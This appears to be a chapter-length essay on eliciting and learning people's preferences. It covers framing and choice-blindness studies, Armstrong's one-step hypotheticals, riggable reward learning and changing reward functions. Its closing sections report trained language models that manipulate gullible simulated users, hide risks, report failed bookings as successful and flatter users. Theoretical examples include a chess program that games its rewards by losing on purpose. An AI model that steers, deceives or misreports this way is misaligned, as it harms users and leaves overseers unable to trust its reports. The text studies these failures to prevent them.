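OpenAI did connect a consultation to a document it uses, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant saw 5 to 20 messages to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ, and ranked four possible replies to each. They also explained their rankings and rated or wrote criteria for a good reply.

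To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, read the Spec and rank the same replies. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

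OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec, but they agreed with one model's interpretation of it, on examples that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training on human preference data probably affects how it interprets the Spec. GPT-5 might therefore have ranked many of the replies as people do even if it hadn't read the Spec. Having it rank them without the Spec would show how much of the 80 per cent the document accounts for.

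OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether rankings under it came closer to people's own. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the answers of a million people this way.

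OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation. That is reasonable, but it means the company decided which of the public's views counted. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology.

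OpenAI also did not show the participants the final proposals. It had inferred general rules from their opinions on particular replies, and it concedes that the only way to be sure of such an inference is to ask the participants.

### Agreeing on a principle and agreeing on a case

There is a simple reason why the two can come apart. Suppose everyone agrees that the household assistant should protect people's health and also respect their choices. In the weighted sums that designers use, this shows only that both weights are positive:

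$$w_{\text{health}} > 0, \qquad w_{\text{choice}} > 0.$$

The assistant could bring up the strict diet again after the person has refused it. If this helps the person's health as much as it intrudes on their choice, whether the assistant should do it depends on whether health or choice has the larger weight, and nobody has been asked about that. Everyone could accept both principles and still divide evenly over the diet. People can also agree on a case for different reasons, just as the three candidate objectives give the same answer about the evening walk for different reasons.

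In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured both kinds of agreement using the criteria from the consultation, which participants had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 messages. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three replies to some of these messages: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite of it that took the criteria into account, and a rewrite that aimed only to be clearer and more helpful. The researchers scored each reply by how well it met the criteria and checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring replies.

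| What the criteria had to predict | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies one person prefers | a little over 60% | 50% |
| Which of two replies ranks higher on average | about 75% | 50% |

The criteria predicted the group's preferences fairly well but individual choices poorly. Even for the group, the reply that scored lower on the criteria won about one comparison in four. Prediction was hard because all three replies were versions of the same well-liked text, and it improved as the difference in scores grew. The scores also combined everyone's criteria, so the study doesn't show how well a person's own principles predict that person's choices.

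These criteria were far more specific than most principles. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was to cite evidence from real trials. A principle such as "Be neutral" would leave much more room for disagreement, so it would probably predict less. The criteria for the same question also included giving arguments for and against and taking a clear, one-sided stance, though no reply could fully do both. Both criteria received positive average ratings, although some criteria were rated only by the person who wrote them.

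Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values carry over from one case to another. They showed participants some cards from interviews about the message they had chosen and some from interviews about the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants selected 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own topic and 38.3 per cent of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards generalise. But a program had picked out cards similar to the participant's own, which would have removed many of those that didn't fit. Participants could also agree that a value applies to an abortion question and still disagree about what the chatbot should reply.

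In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Julia Li (2026) connects such problems to the attitude–behaviour gap, the long-observed difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. She points out that people may act against a value because their circumstances prevent them from following it, or because they are trading it off against another. Acting against a value therefore doesn't prove that someone was insincere about it.

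The household assistant can use such exceptions. If the person says that their health comes first and then refuses the tablet, the assistant should keep both answers and ask what puts them off. "It would make me tired" suggests that they want to feel well from day to day, while "I don't like taking pills" suggests an objection that wasn't on the list.

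## How a question can create the preference it asks about

Suppose the household assistant asks someone why they don't want the tablet, and they answer that it would make them tired. They may have known this for weeks, or they may have worked it out only when asked. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind, so the wording can affect the answer even if the questioner has no stake in it. The response models described so far don't account for this, because they treat an answer as a noisy report of an objective the person already had.

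### Same options, different answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) demonstrated this with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1. The other gave a 33 per cent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing \$2. On average the two are worth almost the same, \$3.95 and \$3.94. Participants chose between the bets in each pair, and later priced each bet separately. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

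Random error can't explain these reversals, because it would produce about as many in the opposite direction, and those were much rarer. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it with real money.

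Changing a description can have the same effect as changing the task. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they told one group that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

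The assistant could run into this when asking about the strict diet. "How many extra years would make it worth it?" directs attention to the years, while "Would you rather eat this or what you eat now?" directs it to the food. If the assistant asked either question ten times, it would get consistent answers and become increasingly confident in an answer that depends on its own wording.

### Defending an answer one never gave

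In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper survey, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was attached to a rigged clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away, revealing reversed versions of two statements beside their original ratings. The researchers then asked them to read some of the statements aloud and explain their views.

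Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first marked. Many gave sensible reasons for the rating, whereas a person who had misread a statement would normally correct it. Still, some may have assumed they misread the statement the first time, or may not have wanted to contradict the researcher.

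The effect can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues used a similar trick with political opinions, then asked participants about the same issues again a week later. Their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been made to give reasons for those answers.

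This is a problem for interviews that ask people why they want what they want. If a language model misunderstands someone, tells them "you said your check-ups matter most to you" and asks why, they may give a reason and then go on believing that check-ups matter most to them. It would be safer for the model to show the person their exact words and ask whether its summary is right before asking for reasons.

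### Suggestions from a language model

Language models can also shift opinions by suggesting words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

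Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, using biased autocomplete suggestions on several social issues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most of them didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. A household assistant that offers three ready-made replies under each question does something similar, even if nobody chose the replies to produce a particular result.

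In much larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people across 707 political issues. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and different instructions by up to 27 per cent, so the effect depends heavily on choices developers make, including ones a user can't see. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Because the models were instructed to persuade, the results don't show how far a neutral interviewer would shift people.

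### Preferences inside a mental model

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to define people's preferences that takes this problem into account. He starts from partial preferences, which are judgements people make within a mental model of a small part of the world. Examples are "I'd rather be rich than poor" and "I don't want to go down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Each compares situations that differ in one respect and are otherwise the same.

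Armstrong's example in *Partial preferences and models* is someone deciding whether to walk or run home. They may think about how tired they are and whether a friend is waiting. They don't think about the GDP of Sweden or how far the Voyager 2 spacecraft is from Earth. If $y^+$ and $y^-$ are two settings of the things they are thinking about, and $z$ stands for everything else, then a partial preference for $y^+$ means that

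$$(y^+, z) \succ (y^-, z) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $\succ$ means "is a better world than" and $Z$ contains only ordinary backgrounds. If Voyager 2 were about to land on the person's head, they would run, but the preference was never meant to cover that. Armstrong later replaced this definition with a more general ordering that can leave some situations unranked, though he said it was less intuitive as a picture of how people think.

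Locating preferences in mental models also avoids the problem that behaviour fits any reward function, because two people who act identically may be making different comparisons in their heads. Armstrong calls this approach a normative assumption, since nothing forces anyone to count these comparisons as preferences. The approach also requires a system to work out what someone's thoughts refer to, which is much harder than recording what they do.

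### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment a person is using very few of these models. Somebody writing an email isn't thinking about their taste in music, but could describe it if asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong compares this to a translator's knowledge, which comes to mind only when there is a sentence to translate. He therefore defines a person's preferences partly by what they would think in response to short interventions, such as a friend's question, an email or a television in the background. The person only has to consider the matter and form a judgement, without saying anything.

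He requires the intervention to be short and to be the first one in the period under consideration, perhaps a week, so that it doesn't change the person much. If the assistant has a thousand possible questions about the tablet, the definition uses the answer the person would have given to each one if it had come first. Nobody can collect all these answers, because only one question can come first, so a system would have to estimate the others.

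These questions can introduce something new, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe, but they can't include a two-hour lecture on the subject. Armstrong also separates simple reactions from composite ones. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, he imagines ten firefighters who could enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them die. Most people need several steps to answer, weighing the relic against an average loss of one life and perhaps asking whether the firefighters volunteered. A yes or no wouldn't show which of those judgements decided the answer.

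Answers about extreme situations would get less weight, even when the person feels certain. People may have no idea what "plant" should mean if plants were conscious, and they may imagine a lasting satisfaction that they wouldn't feel. Armstrong said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that people "don't actually have preferences" about a situation they have never considered. He regards this lack of preferences as a harder problem than contradictory or changeable values. A related difficulty is how far an old concept such as health extends to new situations.

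Some preferences depend on a condition. "I want to eat something different from what I've had this week" is harmless, but "if an argument convinces me that something is good, I want to prefer it" could let in everything that the limit on length keeps out. A system could produce the argument, however long, and then count the new preference as one the person had all along. Armstrong would accept a conditional preference only if its condition could be met by a small amount of information that is unlikely to manipulate anyone. He would also give more weight to conditional preferences that fit the kind of person someone wants to be. He suggests that a general wish to believe any convincing theory might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing.

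### What to do when the answers vary

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely, with an average of about 5.5. They also depend on the time of day and on whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade, which it is. A value-learning system could take the average, but it could also ask which time of day best represents the person, or whether they really value handmade things or just like the word. The person's views about their own preferences would help answer these questions.

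In practice the system gets one or two answers before the questions change how the person sees the violin. Armstrong proposes learning the pattern from other objects. Suppose this person usually offers 2 more in the evening and 1 more when a description includes "handmade". Removing both effects reduces an evening offer of 8 for a "handmade" violin to about 5. But subtracting the extra 1 assumes that the word "handmade" distorts the person's judgement. If they care whether a violin is handmade, the 1 should stay in the price.

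### A neutral question and a leading one

The assistant could ask about the tablet like this:

> A tablet would probably improve your blood pressure readings and make you more tired. We don't expect it to lengthen your life. Would you rather take it or not, or do you have no view yet?

Or it could ask:

> Lots of people your age now protect their future with one simple tablet. Would you like to get your blood pressure under control?

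The second question leaves out the tiredness and suggests a longer life, which the tablet doesn't offer. It mentions what other people do and names no other option, and "under control" implies that something is out of control. A developer could have copied the wording from a leaflet without wanting anyone to take the tablet.

To see how much this could mislead the assistant, suppose that taking the tablet, compared with not taking it, is worth 0 to someone who wants a long life, −1 to someone who wants to feel well, and 1 to someone who wants good readings. Ignore people with no view, and suppose that $\beta = 2$ and that the leading question temporarily adds 1 to the tablet's value for everyone. The last two columns give the assistant's probabilities after the person says "yes" to the leading question.

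| Objective | Prior | "Yes" to neutral question | "Yes" to leading question | Posterior ignoring the wording | Posterior allowing for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long life | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Feeling well | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Good readings | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The leading question raises the overall share of people who say "yes" from 46 to 79 per cent. After a "yes", an assistant that ignores the effect of its wording almost rules out feeling well as the person's objective, although half of the people with that objective would have agreed to the tablet when asked this way.

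The correction in the last column works only if the assistant knows the size of the push and the push wears off. Someone who has said "yes" and explained why may still want the tablet next week. In that case, their earlier preference no longer exists, so the assistant can't recover it by asking.

### Whether there was a preference to find

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Avturchin asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expected the answers to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but not to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions was informative. He set aside the worry about people sticking to their answers because nobody actually asks the questions in his definition. That works for the definition, but the household assistant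 does have to ask, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that Avturchin was right to worry.

Another commenter doubted that preferences exist in the mind, rather than being patterns in people's actions that observers call preferences. Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, takes a similar view in *New year, new research agenda post*. He writes that people are physical systems with no "platonic essence of Value", so learning their values involves choosing how to model them. Assuming that a smoker wants cigarettes makes their behaviour easy to predict, but the smoker may want others to treat the craving as an addiction. Steiner would have the system consider people's wishes about how it models them and revise its rules accordingly.

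Steiner is sceptical that Armstrong's method can do this with short questions. His *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that much of the difficulty is in extracting partial preferences in the first place, since the system has to find out what mental model lies behind each answer. He adds that people often say things about how to combine their preferences that would be disastrous for a system to act on. With short questions, the system starts afresh each time and has no lasting model of the person that could show which of those remarks to discount. In the violin example, a system can't tell whether "handmade" is a bias without knowing much more about the buyer.

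### Whether first reactions should count for so much

A commenter on the violin example asked why later answers should be the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve with more thought. More thought does seem to help with many questions about health. Someone who has spent a weekend thinking about the strict diet and talked to a friend who tried it probably knows better whether they want it than they did in the first two seconds.

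Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively on AI safety, gives a philosophical example of the problem. He values positive conscious experience but doesn't know how to decide whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. A quick reaction wouldn't tell him, and he doubts that standard machine learning could extend his preference to such cases either. People handle these questions by doing philosophy, so a system meant to learn their values may have to understand how they do it. Armstrong replies that the difficulty is part of working out what people's concepts refer to, and agrees that machine learning can't yet do this.

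Wei Dai gives a reason to be wary of long questioning. Image classifiers can fail badly on slightly altered pictures, and he suspects that human judgement is likewise sensible only in a limited, hard-to-define range of situations. A system that keeps looking for what people most want could, without intending to harm them, start searching for inputs on which their judgement fails. Another researcher replied that people can use explicit reasoning to notice when a case is strange. Wei Dai answered that explicit reasoning often goes wrong too, and that some false arguments are extremely persuasive.

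A commenter on another of his posts trusted instinct more than reflection. If someone's grand theory is that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, the commenter would rather they listened to the gut feeling that this is wrong. So neither the quick answer nor the considered one is a safe default. The assistant should record both, along with what the person read or heard in between. If the answers differ greatly, it should ask the person about the change.

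### Who decides what is neutral

Armstrong's method also needs someone to decide which situations are ordinary enough, and which wordings neutral enough, for answers to count. The neutral question about the tablet mentions tiredness. A doctor might say that this puts people off a useful drug, but leaving it out would hide something that matters to anyone who wants to feel well. Steiner argues that calling an influence "manipulation" means refusing to endorse some of the preferences people reveal under it, and that this judgment depends on what those people want their preferences to be.

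Some wordings are still more defensible than others. The leading question suggests that the tablet will lengthen life, which is false, and people with any of the three objectives would object to that. Whether a description should include "handmade" is harder to decide. In such cases the assistant could ask the person which facts they want to hear before they decide, although the wording of that question could also influence the answer. A system that gains from a particular answer shouldn't make these decisions.

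### Precautions that help

The simplest precaution is to vary the wording and order of the options, preferably at random, and compare the answers. Survey researchers have done this for decades, and the disease example shows how well it can expose a preference that depends on the description. If someone prefers the tablet both when the question describes its benefits and when it describes its drawbacks, the assistant can be more confident in that preference. If they don't, the average of the two answers may not describe anything the person wants.

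Good evidence also supports offering balanced alternatives. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) reports that about 60 per cent of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, about 57 per cent agreed with the opposite statement. Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, so at least some of them would have agreed with both. When respondents were asked to choose between the two explanations, about 46 per cent blamed individuals. For the same reason, "Would you rather take the tablet or not?" is better than "Would you like to take the tablet?"

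A "no view" option stops some people from inventing an answer. When Schuman and Presser asked about an obscure farm-trade bill, roughly 30 per cent of people gave an opinion, but only about 10 per cent did when the question offered that option. The option can also hide real preferences. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues found that people chose it more often late in a survey and when they were putting in little effort, and that offering it did not make the remaining answers more reliable. The assistant should therefore treat "no view" as a reason to wait or explain more, rather than conclude that the person doesn't care.

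Repeating a question after a delay catches answers that depend on someone's mood or the time of day, as the repeated kidney comparisons did. It is less useful for catching preferences that the first question created, which Strandberg and colleagues found can last at least a week. The second question should therefore use different wording, and the assistant shouldn't remind the person of their earlier answer until they have answered again.

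Disclosing consequences has weaker support, since some of Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants saw a predicted choice and still favoured a summary that was no more accurate. Telling someone that the tablet causes tiredness does at least correct a mistaken belief. But a general warning that the assistant may be biased would probably achieve little, judging by the autocomplete experiments.

These tests mostly involved single questions to strangers, and none shows how the precautions would work together in an assistant that talks to the same person for years. Armstrong's rules about extreme situations and conditional preferences remain proposals. For now, if the person accepts the tablet on Monday and refuses it the following week when asked in different words, the assistant should assume they haven't made up their mind. It can keep recommending the evening walk and bring up the tablet again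 when the person has a reason to think about it, such as the check-up in March.

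## How a learning system can steer the answers, and what prevents it

The household assistant may have an incentive to ask the leading question about the tablet. Suppose its training rewards it for how well it serves whichever objective the person names. A tablet improves the person's readings within weeks, so the assistant's expected score is 9 if the person names good readings, compared with 4 for feeling well and 3 for a long life.

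If the assistant asks neutrally, people name the objectives with the prior probabilities of 0.5 for a long life, 0.3 for feeling well and 0.2 for good readings. Its average score is then

$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 4.5.$$

Suppose a leading question changes those probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average rises to 6.8, although nobody is better off. A training procedure that tries many wordings and reinforces the ones that precede high scores will tend to arrive at the leading question, even if no one programmed it to persuade people.

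An assistant that only learned about an objective the person already had couldn't benefit this way. When it asked about plans A and B, it expected either to raise the probability of a long life from 0.5 to 0.76, with a chance of 0.58, or to lower it to 0.14, with a chance of 0.42. The average, $0.58 \times 0.76 + 0.42 \times 0.14$, is still 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, no question can make an objective more probable on average. The system has an incentive to steer when its own choices can change that average.

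### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. How far the child can steer the answer depends on what they know about their parents.

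| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother favours banking, the father medicine | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the family that the child can learn by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree, there is no such fact to learn, and the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. The child earns more by asking the mother.

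To define these terms, let $h$ be a complete history of what the system did and observed, and let $\mu$ be a possible environment, which here is a pair of answers the parents would give. The system starts with probabilities $\xi$ for the environments and follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after each history. It is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

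$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

In other words, the environment determines the objective, and the system's actions only help it work out which environment it is in.

The weaker property concerns averages. Write $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ for the average reward function after history $h$. The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$ onwards, the expected value

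$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. With independent parents, asking either one gives an expected reward function of $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ rewards medicine. With parents who are known to differ, asking the mother gives $R_B$ and asking the father gives $R_D$, so the process is riggable.

The child with independent parents can't make banking more likely, but their choice of parent still decides their career whenever the parents would disagree. If the process were uninfluenceable, $\eta$ would assign fixed probabilities to the two careers in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so $\eta$ must give banking a probability of 1 there. By the same reasoning,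 a child who hears "doctor" from the father requires $\eta$ to give banking a probability of 0 in the same environment. These requirements contradict each other, so the process is influenceable.

### Paying for an easier objective

A system with a riggable process may even accept a loss to get the objective it can satisfy most easily. Suppose the child knows that the parents differ, and that the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because banking then brings $10 - 1 = 9$ points and medicine brings only 1. But a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both rather have kept the point.

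Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a system that maximises its expected reward never does this if its process is unriggable. For every riggable process, however, one can replace the reward functions, leaving the rest of the process unchanged, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice.

Some riggable processes look sensible. *learning and manipulating learning*, an essay that introduces the paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people want cake or death. It can ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar. It investigates until it is 99 per cent sure which guard is truthful, then treats that guard's answer as settled. When it is 98 per cent sure, it already expects the guard to say "cake", but death would be easier to maximise. It therefore does best to stop investigating, so that it never has to commit to cake. Picking a guard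 at random and accepting the answer would be proper learning by the essay's standard, even though the AI would learn to deliver death half the time.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally gives 1 point if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can take an action that swaps the reward functions without swapping the sides. It would then earn a point if its opponent won.

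With or without the swap, the program has an even chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the program swaps the rewards and loses on purpose.

The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. The two processes then have the same optimal behaviour.

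For the independent parents, the construction gives each pair of answers its own reward function:

| Parents' answers | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ |
| Both "doctor" | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ |
| One of each | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ |

After the mother says "banker", the first and third rows are equally likely, and their average is $R_B$, as it should be. But the first row penalises any success in medicine, and neither parent asked for that penalty.

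The theorem also covers the chess program, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which losing on purpose is optimal. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the objective depends on facts outside the system's control, but those may be the wrong facts.

### The answer someone would have given

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling a system to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the system can only find out what it is, but if someone will write it in an hour's time, the system can write it itself. The system can't affect the reward that someone *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the system on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but it wouldn't learn from that what the reward would otherwise have been.

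In symbols, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and lets each environment determine the objective that the process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The paper tests this on a small grid. A simulated robot starts next to the father, with the mother two squares away on the other side. Money lies directly above the robot and a stethoscope directly below. Collecting the money adds 10 to the reward if the goal is banking, collecting the stethoscope adds 1 if the goal is medicine, and every move subtracts 0.1. The ordinary robot adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and treats both goals as equally likely if it asks neither. The counterfactual robot's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Armstrong and colleagues score both robots against that goal.

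| Parents' answers | Ordinary robot | Its true reward | Counterfactual robot | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | asks the mother | 5.0 |
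| Unknown, but the parents agree | asks the father | 5.2 | asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot makes an unnecessary trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking for the same reason. Until it asks, it counts the money as half of 10, or 5, which it values at 4.9 after one move. If it asked, it would have to settle for the stethoscope. The third row is weaker evidence, because the ordinary robot scores badly there only if we assume that the mother is right and the father is wrong.

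### What the remedy requires

For the household assistant, the objective could be what the person would have told their doctor in March if nobody had switched the assistant on. Nobody can observe that conversation, so the assistant would have to predict it. It would also need definitions of "told" and "doctor" that have no loopholes for it to exploit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with "asking" and "parent" but do not solve it. Under this default, the person may never have heard of the tablet, so their answer would be free of the assistant's influence but also less informed.

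Making a learning process unriggable also makes it less flexible. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance. Some developers would rather make corrections during learning. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to adjust the reward function according to how satisfied users are, so that the system can correct its own misalignment, and argues that the plan won't work. Armstrong and colleagues hope for processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to change, but they don't offer one.

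A researcher who commented on *learning and manipulating learning* thinks this line of mathematics is most likely a dead end. The researcher imagines a system that is certain from the start that its reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing the system does can change its objective, so it meets the definition, yet it could score highly by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The researcher would add a constraint that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The researcher also warns that a system may behave strangely if its designers build in the false assumption that nobody can influence the objective, but couldn't find a simple example.

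The smiling teacher example is a fair objection to the word "uninfluenceable", which suggests more protection than the definition provides. It is a weaker objection to the theorems, because they concern how a system settles on an objective, not what it does to people afterwards.

### When the person changes

A system can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about health leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her worries. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, although this outcome would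 have horrified her when she made the request.

Carroll and colleagues assign a reward function to each state of mind a person could be in, and ask which of these functions a system should optimize. If the system scores each moment by the reward function the person has at that time, it can gain reward by changing how the person judges things. In their example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he comes to believe the theories, he rates being shown them at +100, so the total reward is positive from the third showing onwards.

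Serving only the initial preferences also has problems. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep steering him back to them even if he later loses interest. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because its objective is still his original ambition.

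A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to work on Bob, since the first step costs it 100. But it does have a reason to show people clickbait, which gets attention now and destroys trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the system should optimise and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most cautious is one of their own, which permits a policy $\pi$ only if

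$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable state of mind } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected reward as judged from that state of mind and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person has to find the system at least as good as no system. For Bob, only doing nothing passes.

### What language models learned from simulated users

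*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for these incentives in trained language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its replies, which came from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

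Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice and report failed bookings as successful. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed the same kinds of behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their background details and treated nearly everyone else properly.

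The precautions they tried gave mixed results. Even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, the harmful behaviour decreased only slightly, while the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity improved. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began to discourage users from making the trip. This is the closest the experiments come to the child who asks the mother, because the model couldn't fulfil the user's wish and steered the user towards one it could.

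The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour in certain situations. They therefore show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people rated the answers and training on human feedback led models to mislead their raters.

### Flattery in deployed models

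A related problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it had become too flattering. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other simultaneous changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That assessment did not come from a controlled experiment, but it fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation a few months before.

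Flattery remains common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more considerations for their position than against it, and that this tendency had not increased significantly since 2024. According to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), training a model to be warm can make it more flattering and less accurate.

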